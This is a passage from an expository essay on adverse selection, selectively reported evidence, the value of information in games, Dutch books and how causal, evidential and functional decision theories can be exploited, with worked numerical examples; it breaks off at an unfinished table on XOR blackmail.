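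*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models this kind of mistake formally. A "cursed" player correctly predicts how often others will take each action but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. In the takeover problem, a fully cursed bidder knows that a bid of b succeeds with probability b/100 but values every firm it buys at 75. It therefore maximises (b/100) × (75 − b) and bids 37.5. This is close to many of the average bids in the card experiment but well below most bids in the original one.

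Overlooking the selection can also make people bid too little. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, reanalyse an experiment by Holt and Sherman in which a computer played the owner and the range of values varied. When the firm was worth between 0.50 and 1.00 to its owner, the best bid was 1.00. A cursed bidder, who sees that a higher offer succeeds more often but misses that it also attracts better firms, would bid only 0.81, and participants bid even less. With values between 1.50 and 6.00, the best bid was 3.00 and the cursed bid was 3.56, and participants bid more than either.

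Thinking harder about the opponent doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. In an example adapted from Cohen and Li, a venture is sound with probability 3/4, and an insider joins only if it is sound. A newcomer who joins earns 1 if the insider joins too. If the insider stays out, the newcomer loses 1 on a sound venture and 5 on an unsound one. Since the insider stays out only when the venture is unsound, the newcomer's expected payoff from joining is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5.

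A cursed newcomer knows exactly when the insider will join, so it expects the insider to stay out a quarter of the time. But when it works out its own payoff, it assumes the venture is still sound three times in four if the insider stays out. It therefore puts its average loss without the insider at 2 instead of 5, so joining seems to be worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25. A level-k player who reasons at level 2 or above stays out. Cohen and Li show that the cursed player keeps joining however many steps of reasoning it takes, because it repeats the same error at each step.

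### Auctions and the winner's curse

Rival bidders can create a similar selection without meaning to. If several companies estimate the value of an oil field and bid accordingly, the winner is likely to be the one that overestimated it most. Economists call this the winner's curse, a name they also use for overbidding in the takeover problem.

Thaler describes 48 auctions in which Bazerman and Samuelson sold jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. In another auction experiment, construction managers who bid for contracts professionally did no better than students. The researchers concluded that the managers avoid losses at work by using rules of thumb that didn't apply in the laboratory.

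The evidence from real auctions is less clear. One analysis of 1,223 oil and gas leases in the Gulf of Mexico found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease. Another, which used a lower discount rate and changed other assumptions, found that the companies had made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 bidders in that analysis would have earned more if they had cut all their bids by some fixed proportion.

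### Used cars

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) applies the same reasoning to a whole market. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, a car with hidden faults, but a buyer does not. Suppose the cars, like the firms in the takeover problem, are worth 0 to 100 to their owners and 50% more to buyers.

Buyers who expect an average car will pay 75. But owners whose cars are worth more than 75 to them won't sell at that price, and the remaining cars are worth only 56 on average to buyers. If the price drops to 56, more owners withdraw, and the average falls to 42. The price falls by a quarter each round until nobody sells a car that is worth anything. *The Market for Lemons* compares this with bad money driving out good.

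Economists call this adverse selection. The buyers in the example can avoid losing money by refusing to trade, but they and the owners then miss an average gain of 25 per car. Trade would continue if the cars were worth more than twice as much to buyers as to their owners, because a buyer who pays b for cars worth b/2 on average to their owners would then gain on average.

Owners who can't prove that their car is good withdraw from the market, so buyers are left with the worse cars. Lecture notes from MIT describe this as roughly the inverse of the unravelling that happens when sellers can prove quality. An independent inspection could restore trade, as long as the seller doesn't control the inspector.

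### Bets between people who know different things

In the takeover and used-car examples, both sides could have gained from a trade. Sometimes the only reason to trade is that two people disagree about what will happen. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) show in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that private information alone should not lead to such a trade if everyone reasons correctly.

In their numerical example, Clara wins a one-dollar bet if this year's crop is good, and David wins it if the crop is bad. The crop's prospects depend on a weather reading from 1 to 5, as in this record of 100 typical years.

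| Reading | Years with a good crop | Years with a bad crop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |

Neither person sees the exact reading. Clara can tell only which of three groups it falls in: {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. David can tell only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Suppose it is 3. Clara knows that it is 3 or 4, and 20 of the 30 years with those readings had a good crop, so she thinks she has a two-in-three chance of winning. David knows that it is 2 or 3, and 20 of the 30 years with those readings had a bad crop, so he also thinks he has a two-in-three chance. Both want to bet, although the true odds are even.

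As in the betting experiment described earlier, each should consider when the other would accept. David would refuse at a reading of 1, because he would know the crop was probably good. So if Clara knows the reading is 1 or 2 and David accepts, it must be 2, which is bad for her, and she should refuse. She should also refuse at 5. David can work this out, so if he knows the reading is 4 or 5 and Clara accepts, it must be 4, which is bad for him, and he should refuse too. That leaves only a reading of 3, where neither has an advantage, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly would decline.

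If David reasons this way but Clara relies only on her own odds, they bet when the reading is 2 or 3. Clara breaks even at 3 but loses three times in four at 2, so she loses an average of 33 cents per bet. David gains this advantage by declining the bets that favour her, as a better-informed bookmaker could, without telling her anything false.

Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem generalises the example under four assumptions:

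- No trader likes taking risks for their own sake.
- Before anyone receives private information, the traders have already made every trade that would benefit one of them without hurting another.
- They agree on how likely each piece of information would be in each possible state of the world, although they may disagree about how likely the states are.
- It is common knowledge that the proposed trade is possible and that everyone accepts it. In other words, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

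Then every trader must be indifferent between making the trade and not. If they all strictly dislike risk, they don't trade at all. Milgrom and Stokey note that a colleague named this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Marx's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

The theorem doesn't cover the takeover problem, because the firm is worth more to the bidder, which violates the second assumption. The fourth assumption is also very demanding, since Clara and David could each know that the other had accepted without drawing the whole chain of conclusions. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), an essay on the economics blog Uneasy Money, argues that the underlying model doesn't explain how prices form, because it assumes every trader can calculate the equilibrium price. The theorem therefore gives little reassurance to a target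 that can't do these calculations as well as its opponent.

### Selected evidence

A deceiver can select evidence as well as deals. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 or 0.7, and the target considers both equally likely. A reporter tosses it ten times and shows the target five of the tosses, all heads. A target who takes this evidence at face value will raise its probability that the coin is biased from 50 to 84 per cent, because five heads are (0.7/0.5)⁵, or about 5.4, times as likely with the biased coin.

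But suppose the reporter wants the target to believe that the coin is biased, and shows five heads whenever ten tosses produce at least five. This happens 62 per cent of the time with a fair coin and 95 per cent of the time with the biased one. A target who is shown five heads should therefore put the probability that the coin is biased at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.62), or about 60 per cent. If the reporter shows nothing, the target should lower the probability to about 11 per cent.

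The rule is to condition on having been shown the evidence, and not only on what the evidence contains. To apply it, the target needs to know how likely the reporter would be to show this evidence under each hypothesis. Write D for the full set of results, E for the evidence shown, H for a hypothesis, and s(E | D) for the probability that the reporter shows E when the full results are D. Then

P(shown E | H) = Σ P(D | H) · s(E | D),

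where the sum runs over every possible D. The target uses this number in Bayes's rule in place of the probability of E itself. The same rule solves the takeover problem, where the owner "shows" an acceptance with probability 1 if the firm's value is at most b and 0 otherwise.

The right conclusion can vary a great deal with the reporter's method, even though the target sees the same five heads each time.

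| How the reporter chose what to show | Probability that the coin is biased |
|---|---|
| The first five tosses, whatever they were | 84% |
| Five heads whenever ten tosses included at least five | 60% |
| Five heads, after tossing until there were five | 50% |
| Every head from ten tosses, leaving out the tails | 29% |

In the last row, the target can infer that the other five tosses were tails, which makes the fair coin more likely.

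People also find this difficult in the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host then opens another door, which is empty, and offers a switch to the remaining one. If the host knows where the prize is and always opens an empty door, switching wins two times in three. If the host opened one of the other doors at random and it was empty, switching wins half the time. If the host offers a switch only to contestants who have already picked the prize door, switching always loses. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) discusses the first version together with the takeover problem because both require people to consider what an event would imply. It cites a 1998 experiment by Friedman in which most participants didn't switch.

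### When the target has the wrong model of the selector

The reporter can profit from a target's wrong model of how it chooses what to show. Suppose it sells tickets that pay £100 if the coin's next toss is heads. A target that takes the five heads at face value thinks a ticket is worth about £67 and will buy one for £65. If the reporter showed five heads because at least five of its ten tosses were heads, the ticket is worth only £62, and the target loses £3 on average. A target that wrongly suspects an honest reporter will turn down a £65 ticket that is worth £67.

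A target can protect itself without being certain of the reporter's method. Suppose it thinks the reporter is equally likely to show the first five tosses or to show five heads whenever it can. The first five tosses would rarely all be heads, so seeing five heads raises the probability of the second method from 50 to 89 per cent. The target then puts the probability that the coin is biased at 63 per cent, close to the figure it would reach if it were sure the reporter had selected the tosses.

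This works only if the target has considered the method the reporter uses. Suppose the target correctly expects the reporter to be selective but believes it tosses the coin ten times, when it tosses it twenty times. Even a fair coin then produces at least five heads 99 per cent of the time, so the report provides almost no evidence. The target still thinks a ticket is worth £62 and buys one for £61, but it is worth £60. The target would have refused that price without the report.

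Counting the reports, as the judge could with the prosecutor, doesn't help here. The target expects the reporter to have five heads to show about 79 per cent of the time, and the reporter can match that rate by staying silent at random about one time in five. The target could instead check how often its tickets win, which is 60 per cent instead of the expected 62. It would need more than 2,000 tickets to be reasonably sure the difference wasn't due to chance, and by then it would have lost about £2,000.

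Asking for the full record of ten tosses doesn't solve the problem if the reporter can choose between records. A complete record with eight heads and two tails, taken at face value, also makes the biased coin about 84 per cent likely. A fair coin gives at least eight heads in only about 5 per cent of ten-toss sequences, but a reporter who makes ten sequences with a fair coin has a 43 per cent chance of getting at least one like this, and with fifty sequences the chance is 94 per cent. The target therefore needs to know how many sequences the reporter made, even if the record it shows is complete and accurate.

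## When knowing more makes a player worse off

A target that cannot find out how a reporter chose its evidence might prefer not to see that evidence. But an agent that reads evidence correctly and has no opponent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. Skyrms goes through the proof in *The Value of Knowledge* and traces the idea to two manuscript pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

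### Good's theorem

The target in the first example chooses between a certain 40 and a 20 per cent chance of 100. In this example, it can first run a free test that comes out favourable before 80 per cent of successes and 20 per cent of failures. The table shows how much each choice after each result adds to the target's average payoff. For instance, a favourable result is followed by a success 16 per cent of the time, so taking the risky option after a favourable result adds 0.16 × 100 = 16.

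| Test result | Safe option | Risky option | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable (32% of the time) | 12.8 | 16 | 16 |
| Unfavourable (68% of the time) | 27.2 | 4 | 27.2 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 43.2 |

Without the test, the target must pick one option for both rows and can get at most 40. With the test, it can pick the larger number in each row and average 43.2. The theorem follows because adding up the larger number in each row can never give less than adding up a single column. The judge's floor of 70 correct verdicts came from the same inequality. The information adds nothing only if one option is best whatever the result. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves extends the theorem to evidence the agent is unsure of, such as a glimpse in poor light.

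### What the theorem assumes

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, argues that the theorem is false without restrictions. The proof relies on several assumptions, most of which Skyrms spells out:

- The information costs nothing.
- Looking does not change the options or the facts that determine their payoffs. Skyrms gives a counterexample from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure.
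- The agent is certain that it will interpret the result by Bayes's rule and then choose the best option. A prisoner could not be certain of this if he expected his captor to implant a "mindworm" that would make him believe the opposite of what he observed.
- The agent's probabilities for the relevant facts do not depend on which option it chooses. Evidential decision theory breaks this assumption, because it judges an option partly by what choosing it would indicate about the world. An evidential agent may refuse to look if it foresees that it would then choose an option that indicates bad news.

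Deception works by making the target misinterpret the result. A target that took every test result to mean its opposite would pick the smaller number in each row and average 16.8. A target that mistakes the deceiver's constant favourable reports for results of the honest test expects to average 43.2 but gets 20. The theorem is still correct about what this target expects, because the calculation uses the target's own probabilities, including its mistaken ones about where the reports come from.

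### When the opponent reacts

In a game, the opponent's move is one of the facts that determine an agent's payoff. If the opponent moves differently because it knows that the agent will be informed, the agent's decision to look has changed those facts, and Good's theorem no longer applies.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The truth is either A or B, with equal probability. A defender can guess A, guess B or decline to guess, and an attacker simultaneously chooses left or right. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

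| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| No guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Wrong guess | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

A defender who doesn't know the truth declines to guess. A guess would be wrong half the time, so it would average −4 or −3 depending on the attacker's move, while declining yields 1 or 3. The attacker can work this out, so it goes right, and the defender gets 3.

Now suppose an adviser (an AI system in the paper) knows the truth, wants the defender to do well and can speak to it privately. Whatever the attacker does, a correct guess earns the defender 1 more than declining, so the adviser reveals the truth and the defender guesses correctly. But the attacker knows about the adviser, so it goes left, and the defender earns only 2. Nobody lies, and the defender makes no mistake. The attacker doesn't gain, since it earns 1 with or without the adviser.

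The defender's payoff depends both on what it knows and on what the attacker thinks it knows.

| | Attacker thinks the defender is uninformed | Attacker thinks the defender is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Defender is uninformed | 3 | 1 |
| Defender is informed | 4 | 2 |

Knowing the truth always adds 1 to the defender's payoff, and the attacker's belief that the defender knows it always subtracts 2. In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) objects to the usual examples of harmful information because they compare two different games. He shows that if the situations with and without the extra information belong to one larger game, and only one player's information improves, that player cannot end up worse off in equilibrium.

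The defender's loss also requires that the players' interests are not completely opposed. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player's equilibrium payoff equals its maximin value. Extra information cannot lower this value, because the player can still use every strategy it had before. Mattsson and colleagues describe a treasure hunt with two possible locations. If only one player picks the right location, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise, each gets 1/2. Two uninformed players average 1/2 each. If only the defender knows the location, it averages 3/4 whatever the attacker picks.

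If both players learn the location, the defender is back to 1/2. In other games, public information can leave the defender worse off than if nobody had learned anything. In another example from Mattsson and colleagues, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who doesn't know which makes a minor attack, leaving the defender with 2. A well-meaning adviser who can publicly prove that the defender is strong will do so, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. But the attacker can now infer from the adviser's silence that the defender is weak, so it makes a major attack and the defender gets −10. The defender's average falls from 2 to −3.5. The adviser would do better to promise silence in every case, but without a binding commitment it would break the promise whenever the defender was strong.

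A well-informed player can also do worse because its rival is harder to predict. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, study global games, in which players typically try to coordinate while unsure about the underlying economic conditions. They find that the player who knows more about these conditions may be less certain what its rival will do, and may earn less than its rival in the only equilibrium.

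### How general the effect is

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) introduces the problem with an older example, in which two competing manufacturers each decide how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If neither firm sees the other's decision, each produces 4 in equilibrium and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing its own, the first firm produces 6, and the second firm's best reply is 3. The price is then 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the second only 9.

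The second firm would like to promise to produce 4 regardless of what it sees, because the first firm's best reply would then be to produce 4 too. But once the second firm has seen the first produce 6, it would earn 8 by keeping the promise and 9 by breaking it, so the first firm has no reason to believe the promise.

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost every game, some change gives a player less information and a higher payoff. They measure information with a single number, such as mutual information, which is how much a signal reveals on average about something else. They then consider all possible small changes to a noisy signal. Some small change will raise the player's expected utility while reducing the amount of information, unless both increase fastest in exactly the same direction, which is rare.

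The result even covers decisions without an opponent, because some errors do more harm than others. In a decision based on one of their examples, a fact is equally likely to be true or false. Acting on it scores 1 if it is true and −2 if it is false, and doing nothing scores 0. One test never gives a false alarm but misses half of the true cases. A player who acts only on positive results averages 0.25 with this test. Another test catches every true case but gives a false alarm in 45 per cent of the false ones. The second test has higher mutual information (0.35 bits compared with 0.31), but the player averages only 0.05 with it, because acting on a false alarm loses 2, while missing a true case only forgoes a gain of 1.

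The example is consistent with Good's theorem, because the theorem compares having a signal with not having it, while the example swaps one signal for another. David Blackwell, another statistician, proved that a lone rational player can never gain from noise added to a signal it already has, so the negative effect also disappears for such a player if that is the only permitted change. In games, a player can still gain from added noise. The second manufacturer would earn 16 instead of 9 if noise completely hid the first one's output.

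Bertschinger and colleagues also give conditions under which a single change both reduces the information and benefits every player, though this is impossible if the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. Their results show that information can be harmful in almost any game, but not that this is common. They suggest studying what share of the possible changes have this effect.

### Threats that cannot arrive

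A player can also benefit from being unable to receive a message. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) points out that a threat is useless if it cannot reach its target. Nobody can intimidate a witness into giving false testimony if the witness is in custody and cannot receive instructions about what to say. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo has no reason to torture a prisoner until the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life. Her visit shows that she cares about her brother and allows a threat to reach her, so Angelo threatens to torture her brother unless she sleeps with him.

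The person making the threat also has to know that it cannot get through. Suppose an extortionist demands £30 from a warehouse owner and always destroys goods worth £100 if it isn't paid. An owner who receives the demand pays £30. If the extortionist knows the owner can't be reached, it has no reason to make the threat, and the owner loses nothing. But if the extortionist wrongly thinks the demand has arrived, the owner never pays and loses the £100 of goods.

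A threat cannot work on someone who does not receive it. Schelling therefore advises soldiers facing a riot to avoid eye contact and not react to jeers, so that the crowd can see that no messages are getting through. In *The Art of Commitment*, he adds that a threat also fails against someone who cannot understand it, and that the other side will probably not bother to make it.

### What makes chosen ignorance work

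An agent that chooses ignorance to influence an opponent has to let the opponent see that choice. In the guessing game, a defender who secretly turns the adviser away earns only 1, because the attacker still goes left. To make the attacker go right, the defender has to convince it that the defender is probably uninformed. If the attacker thinks the defender is informed with probability q, it expects to earn q by going left and 1 − q by going right, so it goes right when q is below 1/2. Denying contact with the adviser won't convince the attacker, since an informed defender would say the same.

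Avoiding the adviser can still help the defender when the attacker sees that choice imperfectly. Suppose the attacker has a check that correctly detects whether the defender consulted the adviser nine times in ten. In one equilibrium, the defender consults the adviser one time in ten. The attacker goes right if the check finds no contact, and goes left five times in eight if it finds contact. The defender then averages 2.875, almost as much as the 3 it could get with a perfect check. In another equilibrium, the defender always consults the adviser and earns 2. The attacker is so sure the defender will do this that it dismisses any contrary result as an error, so the defender gains nothing by staying away.

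The choice not to look must also be binding. Looking adds 1 to the defender's payoff whatever the attacker does, so the attacker should assume that a defender who can still look will look. A player usually has to commit before learning something because, as Schelling notes, nobody can convincingly promise to forget. A player trying to escape extortion could instead move somewhere conspicuously isolated, or have a court freeze its assets so that it cannot pay.

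Secret ballots protect voters in a similar way, but by preventing them from giving information. Voters cannot prove how they voted, so threatening them is pointless. Secrecy has to be compulsory, because otherwise someone could force voters to show their ballots.

Finally, the defender has to make the commitment, and the opponent has to know about it, before the opponent moves. If the attacker has already gone right, refusing the information only lowers the defender's payoff from 4 to 3. The opponent might also commit first. Schelling describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and binds himself to pay no more than $16,000. He gets the house for $16,000 or less unless the seller has already bound himself to accept no less than $19,000. Similarly, cutting the telephone line won't save the warehouse if the extortionist has already set a fire to start automatically unless the money arrives.

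### Two reasons to refuse information

An agent might refuse information because others would react if they knew it had the information, or because it might misread the information. One way to tell which problem the agent has is to consider what would happen if it received the information in secret. The defender in the guessing game would gain 1 from a secret tip, so its only problem is the attacker's reaction. The target that trusts the dishonest reports loses 20 on average even if nobody knows it has read them, so its problem is misreading them.

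The remedies also differ. The target can get its 40 back by quietly ignoring the reports or by correcting its beliefs about their source. The defender has no false beliefs to correct, and quietly ignoring the adviser would reduce its payoff from 2 to 1. It needs the attacker to know that it is uninformed.

An opponent can therefore benefit from giving a rational player accurate information. The first manufacturer earns 18 instead of 16 when the second sees its output, so it would willingly publish the true figure. Artemov and Prud'homme's cautious player also did worse because of true statements, but it had an incomplete picture of its opponent, whereas the second manufacturer does worse despite understanding the situation perfectly.

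An agent can use Bayes's rule to allow for doubts about a source, but sometimes it can foresee that it might apply the rule incorrectly. It then has to decide in advance whether to look. With the free test, the target averages 43.2 if it reads the result correctly and 16.8 if it reads the result backwards, compared with 40 without the test. It should therefore refuse the test if it thinks the chance of reading the result backwards is more than about 12 per cent. If the test were always right, the limit would be about 27 per cent.

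## Losses a decision theory causes without any deception

Most of the losses described so far happened because the target was wrong about something, usually how its opponent behaves. But an agent may lose money even if all its beliefs are reasonable, because its decision rule is at fault. One way to tell these faults apart is to ask whether the agent would still lose to an exploiter that knows no more than it does and tells no lies. Philosophers first applied this test to people's betting odds, and have since used it to argue about causal, evidential and functional decision theory.

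### Losing to someone who knows no more

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. Suppose a bettor thinks that the horses Ajax and Bella each have a probability of 1/2 of winning a race, but puts the probability that either will win at only 3/4. (The probabilities come from an example in Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*.) A bookmaker sells him two tickets for $50 each, one that pays $100 if Ajax wins and one that pays $100 if Bella wins. The bookmaker also buys a ticket from him for $75 that pays $100 if either horse wins. The bettor considers all three prices fair. He has paid $100 and received $75. If Ajax or Bella wins, he collects $100 on one ticket and owes $100 on another, and if neither wins, no ticket pays, so he loses $25 whatever the result.

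The bookmaker needs to know the bettor's odds but nothing about horses. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926 that anyone whose beliefs broke the laws of probability could lose in this way to "a cunning bettor". Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, states explicitly that the bookmaker doesn't have to know more than the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds the converse, that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss for someone whose odds obey those laws.

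Suppose a bookmaker sees how a coin landed and, only if it landed tails, offers a $50 ticket that pays $100 on heads. A bettor who thinks heads has a probability of 1/2, and doesn't know that the bookmaker has looked, considers the price fair and loses $50 every time he buys. His odds are consistent, and any rule that maximises expected utility would let him buy at that price. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore requires that an exploiter not rely on knowledge the agent lacks, since a rational agent can lose to someone better informed.

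Even a certain loss to an equally informed bookmaker can be hard to interpret. Rabinowicz discusses an agent who fears that someone will brainwash her tomorrow. She thinks there is a 1/5 chance of this, and that it would make her give some claim a probability of only 1/2, although today she thinks the claim would still have a probability of 3/4. A bookmaker sells her two bets today. The first costs $1 and pays $5 if she is brainwashed. The second costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true, with a refund if she is not brainwashed. If she is brainwashed, the bookmaker buys back the second bet for $10, which she by then considers fair. She loses $1 in either case, because without the brainwashing she loses the first bet, and with it she gains $4 on the first bet and loses $5 on the second.

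She might foresee all this and still take the bets. If the bookmaker adds a few cents to each offer, and will make tomorrow's offer whatever she does today, then accepting today's bets leaves her better off however she acts tomorrow. Yet she can reasonably distrust beliefs that someone else might implant. Rabinowicz points out that she could avoid the loss by deciding on all three bets together, but she may be unable to control what she does tomorrow. An agent can therefore suffer a guaranteed loss because it cannot commit to its future choices.

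### The probabilities that each theory uses

All three decision theories maximise expected utility, but each uses a different probability. For an option a and a possible state of the world s:

- evidential theory uses P(s | a), the probability of s given that the agent chooses a
- causal theory uses P(s | do(a)), the probability of s if something set the agent's action to a and changed only what the action causes
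- functional theory uses P(s | do(F = a)), where F is the agent's decision procedure, and setting its output to a also changes the output of every copy or accurate model of it.

Newcomb's problem shows the difference. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent facing a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. The agent knows that yesterday a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

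| Theory | Chance of the million if the agent takes one box | Chance of the million if it takes both | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | p | p | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| Functional | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

A causal agent takes both boxes because its choice cannot affect what is already inside them. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever probability the agent gives to the million being there. An evidential agent takes one box because doing so would be good evidence that the box is full. A functional agent also takes one box, but because the predictor's model of the agent should reach the same answer as the agent, much as two working calculators do.

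Causal theorists often reply that the predictor has rewarded irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone could rig a problem to reward any rule, such as choosing the alphabetically first option. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor responds to what agents do, regardless of how they decide. The disagreement continues partly because a causal agent doesn't lose money in Newcomb's problem. It usually leaves with $1,000 and wouldn't pay more than that to play.

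### Selling boxes to a causal agent

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a case in which the causal agent does lose money. A seller offers the agent two closed boxes for $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both know that her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, and that he cannot randomize his choice in a way she can't predict.

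Whichever box the buyer chooses, there is a 75 per cent chance that the seller predicted his choice and left that box empty. A purchase therefore returns 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average and costs $1, so agents that follow evidential or functional decision theory don't buy.

A causal buyer considers how likely each box is to contain money before he takes his own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy the first or second box, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Then

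P(money in first box) + P(money in second box) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀.

The two probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. He therefore values that box at $1.50 or more and buys a box. Once he has paid, he has to count his own choice as evidence about the prediction, so he agrees with the seller that his box is worth only $0.75.

The seller can profit from any accuracy above 50 per cent if she adjusts the prize. With an accuracy of 55 per cent, she could set the prize at $2.10 instead of $3. A causal buyer would value one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but a purchase would return only about $0.95 on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

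Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. A causal buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He loses $0.20, although he could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

It is hard to say what the buyer does wrong on Monday, if anything. An evidential agent who knew that it would follow causal theory on Tuesday would also pay. The buyer is in much the same position as the woman who expects to be brainwashed, since he can foresee a bad choice but can prevent it only by paying. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of causal theory that sticks to whatever plan looked best at the start. A buyer who followed this version would avoid the certain loss by not paying on Monday,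 because refusing both offers is certain to leave him $0.20 better off than paying. But if the seller offered the boxes without the earlier decision, he would still buy one and lose $0.25 on average.

### Whether causal theory can avoid the loss

A buyer could choose a box by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict. He would then find money at least half the time and gain $0.50 or more on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a buyer who follows causal decision theory never strictly prefers to toss the coin, because the toss is never worth more to him than the better of the two boxes. An extra cent in one box could be enough to make him buy that box without tossing. The seller could also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. He would then have a reason not to toss the coin, and would go back to choosing predictably.

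*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) uses an example to show how little causal decision theory values being unpredictable. Death has already predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and has told him that they will meet. The man dies if they are in the same city, and he values his life at $1,000. Death's predictions are perfect, but for $1 the man can buy a coin whose result Death cannot foresee. Using the coin would raise his chance of living from zero to one half.

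Under causal decision theory, he should not buy the coin. If he assigns probability p to Death being in Damascus, then staying in Damascus is worth $1,000 × (1 − p) and going to Aleppo is worth $1,000 × p. These values add up to $1,000, so at least one is $500 or more, while the coin is worth $499 after its $1 price. Levinstein and Soares adapted the case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed.

Some causal theorists add a requirement of ratifiability: a choice must still look best once the agent knows that it will make that choice. None of the buyer's options meets this requirement. If he knows he will buy one box, the other looks better. If he knows he will buy neither, both are probably full, so he should buy one. An unpredictable coin toss would be ratifiable in the original case, but not if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will toss a coin.

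Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer let the buyer judge the boxes by what he believed before deliberating. Schwarz prefers a version of causal theory in which a choice must have the highest expected utility at the time the agent makes it. As soon as the buyer leans towards one box, he should expect it to be empty, so he never settles on buying it. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't predict how the buyer will resolve this indecision, the buyer makes a profit on average, has no reason to pay the $0.20 and does better than an evidential agent.

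If the seller can foresee the buyer's choice, no choice is stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, but he could understand someone who said that rationality gives no answer here. His version of causal decision theory therefore doesn't recommend taking the losing deal, but it doesn't firmly recommend that a predictable buyer refuse it either.

Schwarz finds another case, by Dmitri Gallow, more troubling. An agent picks one of three boxes arranged in a circle and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. A predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a debt of $100 in the third. Suppose the agent has picked box A. If it expects to keep A, then A is probably empty and B probably contains $100, so it should swap. If it expects to swap for B, then A probably contains the debt and B is probably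 empty, so again it should swap. If the predictor is never wrong, the agent always pays $60 for an empty box, while an evidential agent keeps its first box and breaks even.

Schwarz accepts that causal theory recommends the swap, even in his version. He defends it by arguing that the predictor treats causal agents worse from the start, because she puts the debt in the first box of anyone she expects to swap. Causal theorists give a similar defence in Newcomb's problem. But here the agent ends up poorer than it began, so anyone who can predict causal agents and collect the fee has a reason to set up the game.

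As a possible repair, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a buyer consider several sets of probabilities, including one in which the first box is probably empty and one in which the second is, and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Such a buyer would buy neither box but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The rule protects him through caution, as the maximin strategies described earlier do.

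### A truthful letter about termites

Evidential theory has a similar weakness. In an example that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

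- There are no termites, and she will pay after receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and she will not pay after receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. An evidential homeowner reasons that if she pays, the house has no termites and she loses only $1,000, but if she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. She pays, although paying can't remove any termites. A causal homeowner refuses for that reason. A functional homeowner also refuses, because changing the output of her decision procedure would change when the predictor sends the letter but not whether the house has termites.

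Suppose one house in a hundred has termites, and the predictor is always right.

| Homeowner's policy | If there are no termites | If there are termites | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
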